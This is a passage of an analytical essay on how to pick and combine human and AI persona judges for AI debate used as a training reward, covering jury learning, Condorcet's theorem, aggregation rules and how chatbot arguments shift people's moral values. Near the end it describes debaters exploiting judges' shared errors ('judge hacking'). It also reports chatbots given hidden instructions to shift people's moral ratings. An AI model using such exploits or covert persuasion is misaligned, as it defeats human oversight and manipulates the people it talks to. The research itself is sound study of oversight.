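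This is a rough study of a single employment case. It classifies as demographic a question about whether employers should consider race in hiring, although the answer is an attitude. It also doesn't report how well demographics alone predicted verdicts, and demographics may have carried some of the same information as the attitudes.

Gordon and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. They predicted how toxic each rater would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model, which ignored who the rater was, had an average error of 0.90 points. Adding information about the rater's groups, which included politics and the importance of religion as well as race and gender, reduced the error to 0.81. Identifying the individual rater as well reduced it to 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the total improvement. Some of the rest may reflect how harshly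 a person rates everything, which isn't a difference in moral outlook.

The demographic trait that best predicts people's ratings also changes with the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared five collections of ratings and found that race was the strongest demographic predictor for politeness, but age was the strongest for offensiveness. A panel balanced for one question may therefore need a different mix of judges for another.

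For euthanasia, a few questions about religion, suffering and the duties of doctors would probably balance a panel better than census categories. But if the answers predict verdicts, a designer can also use them to pick judges who are likely to reach a particular verdict. US courts face a similar problem. They let lawyers question prospective jurors about their beliefs, but forbid them to exclude anyone because of race or sex. Gordon and colleagues suggest that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people concerned can challenge it. A developer could also commit to the composition before anyone sees the debate.

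### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues built a system for moderating online comments that makes the choice of judges explicit. They developed it using 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all.

The system first learns to predict how each rater would rate a comment, including one that nobody has rated yet. Much like a film recommendation service, it combines the text of the comment with what it has learned about the rater and the groups she belongs to.

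Next, the designer specifies what kinds of people fill the twelve seats, for example six women and six men, or a group that includes three Black conservatives. The composition can depend on the comment, so that more women judge comments about women.

Finally, the system randomly picks real raters who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and reports the median result. It also reports what share of the juries agreed, for instance that 85% would call the comment toxic.

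The same predictions show how easily a different panel would reverse the verdict. If *p* lists the number of seats each group has, the system searches for another list *p\** that minimises

Σ (pₖ − p\*ₖ)²,

while keeping the total at twelve and reversing the outcome. Suppose religious judges have a 25% predicted chance of voting for legal euthanasia and secular judges have an 80% chance. With six of each, the average is 52.5%, a narrow win. Replacing one secular judge with a religious one lowers it to 47.9%. A developer who learned that one seat had decided the verdict might reasonably refuse to train on it.

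Gordon and colleagues reported that the system was more accurate than a standard model for every group they examined. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 points to 0.65. Sixteen moderators then composed juries, which contained 2.9 times as many non-White members as the implicit jury. These juries reversed 13.6% of a standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual.

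That percentage probably overstates the effect of choosing different people. Jury learning also predicted the original raters' average rating better than the standard model did, so some decisions would have changed even with the original mix of raters. A cleaner test would have compared the old and new mixes using the same system. The 18 moderators who composed the juries were also all under 35, and pensioners might have composed different ones.

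Jury learning had mixed results when Xu and colleagues retested it on their five collections, using a newer language model to read the text. It was often the second-best method but did much worse on toxicity, apparently on the same 107,620 comments that Gordon and colleagues had used. Only 40% of the raters in that test overlapped between the training and test data, which may explain the drop, since the method relies on a person's earlier ratings. Xu and colleagues' own system, in which different parts of the network can specialise in different demographic groups, did best on toxicity but less well on safety ratings, where demographics predicted little.

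*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses "jury" differently, to mean a panel of AI models whose combined score should match the average of three human raters. Such a jury can be useful for grading summaries, but it discards the disagreement that jury learning tries to preserve. Combining different models also doesn't guarantee different judgments. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that juries drawn from several model families were less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent.

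Using jury learning for debates would require each judge to have decided many earlier debates. Each rater in the original study had labelled at least 20 short comments, and reading 20 debates takes much longer. Someone's verdicts on taxes or school uniforms may also be little help in predicting how they would vote on euthanasia.

### Persona judges as substitutes for people

A persona judge can be built from a description of a person, without a history of her verdicts. To be a good substitute, it should give the verdict she would have given, even when she would have been wrong. Rahman and colleagues' persona judges were more accurate than people on COVID-19 claims, but that accuracy doesn't show that they are good substitutes.

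Language models often match people's average moral judgments but not the extent of their disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes repetitions of the Moral Machine experiment in which larger models shared people's overall preferences but chose the preferred option in almost every case. A panel of personas could therefore vote unanimously to save the younger group, although about one person in four chose to save the older one.

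Giving model judges a variety of personas could restore some of this disagreement, but the demographic details that developers usually supply may have little effect. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models judge a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. They gave the models personas that matched the age, gender and student status of two groups of human participants. A difference of almost 16 years in a persona's age changed its ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. Wu and Dreher did not have each participant's details, so they could not check whether age mattered more among people.

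The models also seemed to interpret the doctor differently from people. People thought a doctor who reported the fraud had a stronger sense of duty and more hostility towards colleagues than one who kept silent, but no greater wish to help others. Every model rated the reporting doctor's wish to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, but the models did not consistently rate that doctor as more hostile. Most of them also gave hostility less weight than people did when judging the doctor's character. A debater who argued that a whistle-blower had acted out of spite might therefore persuade people but not their personas.

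A high correlation can hide such failures. Across the four versions of the story, one small model's ratings of the doctor's character correlated at 0.92 with people's. Yet it rated a doctor who kept silent almost the same as one who went to the press (4.09 and 4.08).

Personas with different descriptions can also share a bias. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that nearly all the models tested blamed the narrator of a moral dilemma more than human readers did. Assigning personas changed how much blame the models gave, and authoritarian right-wing personas were the harshest, but in the GPT-4o results every group of personas still blamed the narrator more than humans did on average. A politically balanced panel of personas could therefore still be harsher than human readers.

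Language models can also miss small changes of wording that matter morally. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while four models rated the two campaigns about the same. Those models are now old, and newer ones may rate the campaigns differently. But a single word can decide a debate, so a developer would have to check.

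### How models judge debate speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to a debate judge's job. They took 631 opening speeches on controversial topics, each rated by 15 people, and had 23 models rate them from 1 to 5. Several models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The stronger models also ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores.

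The difference was largest for speeches written by machines. Qwen-2.5-72B and people both scored speeches by human experts at about 4, but Qwen scored those by GPT-2, an early language model, at about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches, although averaging 15 people's scores also smooths out extreme opinions.

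A judge who only has to pick a winner can score both sides too low without changing the verdict. Exaggerating the gap between them is more of a problem if the developer also trains on the judge's confidence, because a close debate may then look one-sided. The study used no personas and mainly compared models with the average of 15 people's ratings, so it doesn't show whether a model could reproduce the judgments of the three raters who disliked a speech that the other twelve admired.

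### What a designer would have to check

Before using persona judges, a designer would need to compare their verdicts with those of real people in the chosen population, on debates that she had not used to develop the personas. She should compare the whole distribution of verdicts on each debate, not only the average. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does this for a set of dilemmas, giving models personas drawn from the self-reported backgrounds of the people who judged the dilemmas. The designer should also make this comparison within each group on her panel, because a model could match the national split on euthanasia by making every religious persona vote one way and every secular persona the other.

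Even if personas match the distribution of people's views, they may not represent individuals. Suppose 60% of people and 60% of their personas support legal euthanasia, but the supporting personas are randomly assigned. On average, only 52% of personas would agree with their human counterparts (0.6² + 0.4²). Such personas may be good enough for estimating how a population would vote, but they are useless if the panel is supposed to include a particular patient's point of view.

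Personas, too, need to judge the same transcript several times, so that the designer can tell differences between personas from noise. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly repeats a moral foundations questionnaire with each persona.

The designer could also test whether personas respond to arguments as people do, by removing one argument from the euthanasia transcript, or reversing a fact, and seeing whether the same groups change their votes. Personas that match people's opinions before a debate may still respond to it differently. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate overall, while copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had been told to hold a false belief became slightly less accurate.

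Passing these tests once would not be enough for training, because debaters may learn to exploit the personas with arguments that no human judge has ever seen. The designer would have to keep sending a random share of new debates to people, and stop relying on the personas when their verdicts diverge from the human ones. Sending people only the debates that divide the personas would require less human judging, but it would miss cases where the personas agree and people don't.

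## How to combine the verdicts of judges who disagree

Suppose twelve people read the euthanasia debate, and seven side with one debater and five with the other. To compute a training reward, the developer has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns the panel's verdicts into one result. The obvious choice is majority vote. The best-known mathematical argument for it dates from the eighteenth century and assumes that the question has a right answer.

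### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described a jury that has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each judge has the same probability of picking the correct answer, and it is more than one half. The judges vote for what they believe, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

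With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time: all three are right 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do even worse.

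Judges usually differ in ability, so giving them equal votes is rarely ideal. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, explain that the most accurate rule gives each judge a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. In their example, three judges are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority of the five is right 82% of the time. The best weights give the most accurate judge more influence than the other four together, so she decides alone and the panel is right 90% of the time. A judge who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the other side.

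These weights require knowing how good each judge is. Abramowitz and colleagues consider a chair who estimates a judge's ability from how often the judge would agree with the chair. In their example, a chair who is right only 60% of the time would bring the panel's accuracy to 89.8%. This works because all the judges are trying to find the same correct answer, so agreement is a sign of competence. On euthanasia, the same method would give the most weight to judges who share the chair's morals, and would count the votes of judges who usually disagree with her as votes for the other side.

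The theorem has the same limitation. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the judges of the euthanasia debate are right 60% or 40% of the time, or whether adding more of them helps. Even if moral truths exist, so that *p* has a value we can't measure, we would still need a reason to think that it is above one half on this question, and that judges who grew up in the same culture make independent mistakes. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, and a larger panel of their members would not have corrected the error.

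### What a larger panel does buy

A developer can avoid the problem by defining the right answer as whatever most of the population would say. Then *p* is the share of people who hold the majority view, selecting judges at random makes their votes independent, and the theorem gives the probability that the majority of the sample agrees with the majority of the population.

If a population splits 55 to 45, a random panel of three will side with the minority about 43% of the time. A panel of 101 will do so about 16% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. Larger panels are therefore more likely to match the majority view of the population that the developer chose.

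The size of the panel can also change how strongly training rewards debaters for taking the popular side. Suppose the winner of a majority vote gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. The debater on the more popular side would win 55% of the time before one random judge, 57% before three and 84% before 101. The population's opinions are the same in each case, but the largest panel turns a slight majority into a strong incentive. If the reward is the share of votes instead, that debater gets 0.55 on average whatever the size of the panel, and a larger panel only makes the reward less random. Over many debates, a developer could get the same average by sending each debate to one random judge, which would be much cheaper.

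### People who vote and people who talk

Carro and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiments on panels of judges in AI debate, analysing 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 by AI judges. The questions were all factual and covered ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and lab-made mirror images of biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the judge believed.

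Each participant first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. This let the researchers recruit roughly equal numbers of people who started with a true belief and people who started with a false one. Participants then answered a more specific question, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and answered the question again. Some later discussed it in a chat room and answered a third time.

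| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
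| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains for the single judge and the two kinds of vote were statistically significant, and the others were not. Among the 92 single judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one after the debate, and only 4 did the opposite. These judges had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their improvement may be a return to a more typical level. Consultancy changed about as many answers for the worse as for the better, yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

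Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any panel procedure. They took 216 people who had read debates separately, grouped them into 72 sets of three who had read the same debate, and counted the answers in each set, so the members never voted together. The majority's accuracy rose by 19 points, close to what Condorcet's formula predicts from the individual answers. Individual accuracy rose by 13 points. When judges are right about half the time, the accuracy of a majority of three changes 1.5 times as fast as individual accuracy, p (the slope of the formula is 6p(1 − p), or 1.5 at p = 0.5), so the predicted gain is 13 × 1.5, or 19.5 points. Voting would magnify a fall in individual accuracy in the same way.

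Voting also magnified the effect of judges' prior beliefs. After a debate, single judges who had started with the true general belief were right 70% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had started with the false one. Groups in which most members had started with the true belief were right 83% of the time, compared with 42% for groups in which most had started with the false one. The gap grew from 26 percentage points to 42. A majority vote can therefore make verdicts depend more on who the judges are if the members of a panel share an outlook.

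Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of groups that got the right answer by only two out of 72. This was despite a link between confidence and accuracy: people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. On moral questions, confidence may not indicate accuracy. If people who believe that killing is always wrong are surer of themselves than people who weigh each case, this rule gives more weight to the votes of those who believe it is always wrong.

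When people talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who talked to two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the answers, improved slightly, but the improvement could easily be due to chance.

### Panels of AI judges

AI judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, mainly because it tended to favour whichever argument it read first.

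To create disagreement, the researchers told half of the AI judges to hold the true general belief and half to hold the false one. Debate moved both groups of Claude Sonnet 4 judges further towards the belief they had been given. Those with the true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%, and those with the false one from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy moved both groups towards the middle, from 92% to 75% and from 11% to 21%, presumably because the judges deferred to whatever the consultant argued. Debate helped some other models more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 50.3% to 60.1% overall.

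The researchers then built panels of three and seven judges in which either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others used a mix of five models with demographic personas.

| Panel and procedure | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
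| 3 copies, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| 7 copies, confidence-weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 3 copies, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 mixed judges, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for free discussion show the accuracy of individual judges, and the others show the accuracy of the panel's decision. The fall during forced consensus and the rise when seven mixed judges talked were the only statistically significant changes in the table. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably change the final accuracy of any procedure.

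In discussion, judges moved towards the majority of their panel. In panels of three copies of the same model, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of judges in the minority and 5% of those in the majority changed their answer.

In panels of copies, lone correct judges gave up their answers more often (26%) than lone mistaken judges corrected theirs (18%), although the correct judges had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive, which would count against the central hope of debate, but with panels of three the difference could be due to chance. In panels of seven mixed judges, the pattern clearly reversed, with 28% of mistaken minority judges correcting themselves and 11% of correct ones giving in.

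Some of the harm from forced consensus comes from the scoring. About 4% of the panels (roughly 16) never reached agreement, and the researchers counted them as wrong. The number of correct panels fell by 19 during the discussion, so deadlock could account for most of the loss. If the question were whether to permit euthanasia, a deadlock would accurately reflect the panel's opinion.

The benefit of mixing judges is also hard to interpret. The mixed panels differed from the others in both their models and their personas, so either could be responsible. The false belief took hold less firmly in the mixed panels, perhaps because the models reminded each other of facts they already knew. Judges who disagree about euthanasia have no such shared knowledge to rely on. The researchers also didn't test voting in mixed panels, so discussion may be no better than counting the judges' votes.

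Carro and colleagues left out politically polarised questions because they could not have scored the answers. They plan a separate study of subjective questions, with measures such as bias and fairness. Some of their current measures would work without an answer key, including how often judges change their minds under pressure from a majority. If people gave way as often as these models did, a panel could reach a unanimous verdict on euthanasia even though a third of its members had privately disagreed at first.

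### How many opinions an AI jury contains

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and so do different models, though less often. Statisticians express this as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0, ten judges are worth ten. With ρ = 1, they are worth one. However many judges the developer adds, the total can't exceed 1/ρ.

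Several groups measured this correlation in 2026, all on questions with known or agreed answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 configurations of AI judges to check product information for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could raise that to at most 2.8. The correlation was higher within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still did better than any single member.

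The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

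Sampling the same model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by models in the Qwen3 family on one test. Combining five votes from the smallest of these models raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Picking the best judges doesn't solve the problem either, because good judges tend to fail on the same hard items. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible juries of three from a pool of five judges, and the best jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

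None of these figures can be calculated for euthanasia, because ρ measures shared errors and nobody can say which votes are errors. A developer could instead measure how often two AI judges both disagree with the human vote on the same debates. If they often do, a unanimous AI jury shows mainly that the models had similar training. A similar calculation can be done for people, but the result has to be interpreted differently. Ten members of the same church may vote alike because they share a principle, and someone who thinks the principle is right will not see their agreement as a flaw in the jury.

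Shared errors also make judge hacking easier, because a debater who exploits one predictable mistake can win every vote. In a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata study debates that break a question into smaller ones and debate those in turn. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as an urgent call for solutions. Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win such debates, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve any error that most jurors share. They leave open whether jurors should talk to each other, how to use jurors' confidence, how to make a jury diverse enough, and whether to combine people with AI models.

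Suppose a misleading argument works on a third of possible jurors. It would win over a panel of eleven identical jurors a third of the time, because all or none of them would fall for it. It would win a majority of eleven independently chosen jurors only about 12% of the time. But debaters in training can look for a second misleading argument that works on the rest. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments argued fixed statements and weren't trained against these panels, so the results apply to juries facing average debaters. Voudouris, Witte and Akata think the worst case matters more.

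### Consistent judges, inconsistent panels

Even a panel of careful, honest people can contradict itself. Suppose debater A argues for banning factory farming from two premises: hens on these farms suffer badly, and a state may ban any farming that makes animals suffer badly. Each judge below accepts the ban only if she accepts both premises.

| | Hens suffer badly | The state may ban such farming | Ban factory farming |
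|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last row is logically inconsistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it isn't especially rare. If each judge had a 60% chance of accepting each premise, independently of everything else, about one in eight three-judge panels would end up in this position.

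The dilemma matters for debate because a debate usually narrows to one disputed claim. If B attacks either premise and the panel votes on that premise, A wins by two to one, but if the panel votes on the ban itself, B wins by two to one. The reward therefore depends on whether the developer asks about the steps or the conclusion. A recursive debate, in which judges decide the smaller questions, would teach the system to support a ban that most of the panel rejects.

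A panel that votes on the premises can give reasons for its decision. Voting on the conclusion ensures that at least two of the three judges agree with the result, though they reject the ban for incompatible reasons. A developer has to choose the method before the debate, because afterwards she could pick whichever one gives the answer she wants.

Condorcet also described a second paradox, which appears when there are more than two answers. Suppose the options are to ban factory farms, set stricter welfare standards or leave the law alone, and the system debates them two at a time.

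| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Ban | Standards | No change |
| Second judge | Standards | No change | Ban |
| Third judge | No change | Ban | Standards |

The third judge could rank standards last because he thinks they raise prices while making people comfortable with farms that ought either to operate freely or to close. The first and third judges prefer a ban to standards, the first and second prefer standards to no change, and the second and third prefer no change to a ban. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If three judges ranked three options at random, such a cycle would occur about 5.6% of the time.

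If a developer stages two debates and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second, the remaining option always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. For example, if a ban first defeats standards, it then loses to no change, but if standards first defeat no change, they then lose to a ban.

Training runs into trouble too. Developers commonly turn pairwise verdicts into a reward by giving each answer a score *r*, such that the log-odds of x beating y are r(x) − r(y). Going round the cycle, the three differences must add up to zero:

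[r(ban) − r(standards)] + [r(standards) − r(no change)] + [r(no change) − r(ban)] = 0.

If three options form a cycle in which each beats the next by two votes to one, each difference in score should be log 2, or about 0.69, and the three differences should sum to 2.08. No set of scores can satisfy this, because the differences around a cycle always sum to zero. The best fit gives all three options the same score, so the system learns that the panel is indifferent, although each judge has a clear favourite. A system that learns by debating a copy of itself could instead keep moving from one answer to the next, because there is always another that beats the current one. Asking judges for a full ranking would at least show the developer that a cycle exists.

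### Four rules and the rewards they send

To compare the main aggregation rules, suppose a panel has 50 progressives and 50 conservatives, and debater A can argue for the ban in two ways. If A talks about the hens' distress, 45 progressives and 17 conservatives vote for the ban, 62 in all. If A argues that factory farms have ruined traditional family farms, 30 progressives and 28 conservatives vote for it, 58 in all. Under every rule but the last, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 if nobody wins. The last rule gives each side its share of the votes minus the other side's.

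| Rule | A's reward for the case about distress | A's reward for the case about family farms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | +1 | +1 |
| Two-thirds majority | 0 | 0 |
| Majority in both camps | 0 | +1 |
| Share of the votes | +0.24 | +0.16 |

**Simple majority.** Debater A gets the same reward for any case that wins a majority, so it has no reason to prefer one winning case over another. On a panel of 100, once A is sure of 51 votes, it gains nothing by answering the objections of the other 49, and a debater that can predict the panel will concentrate on the judges near the middle. A question that splits people 55 to 45 can also produce the same reward as one that splits them 95 to 5. This rule fails people who are in the minority on the same question every time. In the euthanasia debate, a religious minority might lose every verdict by a few votes, and the trained system would answer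 without taking its members' views into account.

A **supermajority** rule that requires two-thirds of the votes prevents a narrow majority from deciding a question on which people are deeply divided. Some old courts required a larger majority for one outcome than for the other. As *when consensus acquits* describes, the Mishnah, an ancient collection of Jewish law, allows a majority of one to acquit a defendant but requires a majority of two to convict, because wrongly convicting someone is worse than wrongly acquitting them. In disputes about money, where neither error is clearly worse, a majority of one is enough for either side.

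On a divided question, this rule often gives the AI no reward. If the population splits 55 to 45 and a panel of twelve needs eight votes, the popular side will win about 30% of the time, the other side 11%, and neither side 58%. When neither wins, the AI keeps an opinion the panel didn't choose, such as one it picked up from the text it first trained on. If the developer instead treats a failed vote as a vote for the existing law, the rule fails everyone the existing law harms, including hens.

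**Agreement across opposed groups.** Of the four rules, only the one that requires a majority in each camp gives A a clear reason to choose the case about family farms. Debaters trained with it would look for arguments that opposing camps can accept, which may be the closest a reward can come to encouraging compromise. They may also learn to be vague, because camps agree more easily on a proposal that each can read in its own way.

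The details matter here. A developer might try to reward each debater according to its support in the camp that likes it least. If fractions *a* and *b* of the two camps vote for A, then A's lowest support is min(a, b) and B's is 1 − max(a, b). In a zero-sum game, A's reward is the difference:

min(a, b) − [1 − max(a, b)] = a + b − 1.

With two camps of equal size, that equals A's margin in the overall vote. For the case about distress, it is 0.90 + 0.34 − 1 = 0.24, as in the last row of the table, and A again prefers the argument that divides people. The rule needs a threshold in each camp, or a reward that isn't zero-sum, to have the intended effect.

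It also gives each camp a veto, so a panel of slaveholders and abolitionists in the 1850s would never have rewarded the case for abolition, however good the arguments were. It protects only the camps that the designer thought to name. Disabled people who fear legal euthanasia might be split between progressives and conservatives, and both camps could approve a law that most of these disabled people oppose.

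**The whole distribution.** The developer can also keep all the votes and record that 62 judges supported the ban and 38 opposed it, with the numbers for each camp. If the developer rewards debaters by their share of the votes, they have a reason to win over any judge they can, whether or not they already have a majority. In the example, this reward favours the case about distress because that case wins four more votes, even though it leaves the camps further apart.

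If a system is rewarded by vote share and can choose which side to defend, it gets the most reward by always choosing the side that wins more votes on average, even if that side averages only 55%. Its answers then don't reflect the split among the judges. To preserve the disagreement, the developer would have to train the system to predict the votes rather than to win them. She could, for example, use the Brier score to compare the system's stated probability with the vote of a random judge. If 62% of judges support the ban, the system gets its best average score by giving a probability of 62%.

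A user who asked about factory farming would then learn how people divide, and perhaps which arguments persuaded each side. That doesn't help a user who wanted to decide what to think. It also does little for small groups with a lot at stake, such as incurably ill patients, unless the developer reports their votes separately. And an AI system that buys food for a hospital still has to decide whether to order the eggs. If it follows the majority, it is using a simple majority again, and the 38% are no better off.

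## Whether hearing AI arguments changes a judge's values

Every rule for combining verdicts treats the judges' values as fixed, but a judge's values may change over months of listening to AI systems argue about farming, euthanasia and punishment. Three experiments from 2026 measured whether conversations with AI change people's moral views, and their results seem to conflict. In two, the change lasted at least two weeks, and in the third it had mostly disappeared within minutes.

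### What exactly has changed?

The second judge of the factory-farming debate, who gives tradition the most weight, had a total of −0.14 and voted against the ban. If she votes for it after a month of judging, an experiment could detect four different changes in her.

| What changed | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | She now votes for the ban | Ask for her verdict on the same question again |
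| Factual belief | She now thinks hens suffer more | Ask her to estimate how much they suffer |
| Answers to moral dilemmas | She now also condemns fur farms and bullfights | Have her judge a set of cases before and after |
| Ranking of values | She now puts suffering above tradition | Give her a questionnaire that mentions no particular case |

A new verdict could come from any of the other changes, or from noise alone. A new belief about hens would not be enough to change this judge's verdict, but moving about 0.11 of her weight from tradition to suffering would bring her total to zero.

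*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI weakened people's belief in false claims but did not lastingly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

How long a change in a judge's values must last to matter depends on how often she judges debates. Irving and Askell roughly estimate that each judge might decide about a thousand debates, which would be about eight per working day if spread over six months. A shift that fades in minutes can still affect the verdict she is about to give. If it lasts until the next debate, an hour later, the effects of several debates can add up. A shift that lasts two weeks would still be present for about 80 more debates.

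### Moral advice from ChatGPT in 2022

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested ChatGPT's influence on moral verdicts within weeks of its release, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then gave each of 1,851 US residents one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

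The advice influenced judgments in both versions, and it reversed the majority view on pushing the stranger. It had about as much influence when people knew it came from ChatGPT as when the researchers attributed it to a "moral advisor". Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them must have been wrong, because the judgments they said they would have made also varied with the advice they happened to receive.

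Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. People may remember an argument better if it impressed them, so the effect on everyone who read the advice may have been smaller. The experiment also had no follow-up and measured only one verdict per person. It is good evidence that a one-sided argument can change a verdict without the judge realising it, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

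### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added a follow-up in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight cases of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each case, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the case again.

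In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the cases again 14 to 16 days later. All of them had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued for leniency, and 26 also had one in which it argued for strictness.

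| Conversation | Rating before | Rating right after | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Comparing people's ratings with their own earlier ones, Teng and colleagues report large effects that grew over the two weeks. For leniency, Cohen's *d* was 0.83 right after the conversation and 1.05 at the follow-up. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Teng and colleagues also compared the persuasive conversations with the neutral ones, and those test results imply a smaller effect of about 0.5 at first and 0.3 two weeks later.

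Even these figures may be too high, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one next time even without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at the neutral-chat cases that people had initially rated above 5. Those ratings did not change significantly during the five-minute chat, so the immediate effect of persuasion seems real. Over the next two weeks, however, they fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The gap between the two therefore narrowed, and some of the drop that Teng and colleagues attribute to persuasion would probably have happened anyway.

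In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) exposed people to many more arguments. They programmed one version of GPT-4o to reason from deontological rules, such as a duty not to kill, and another to reason from utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most well-being overall.

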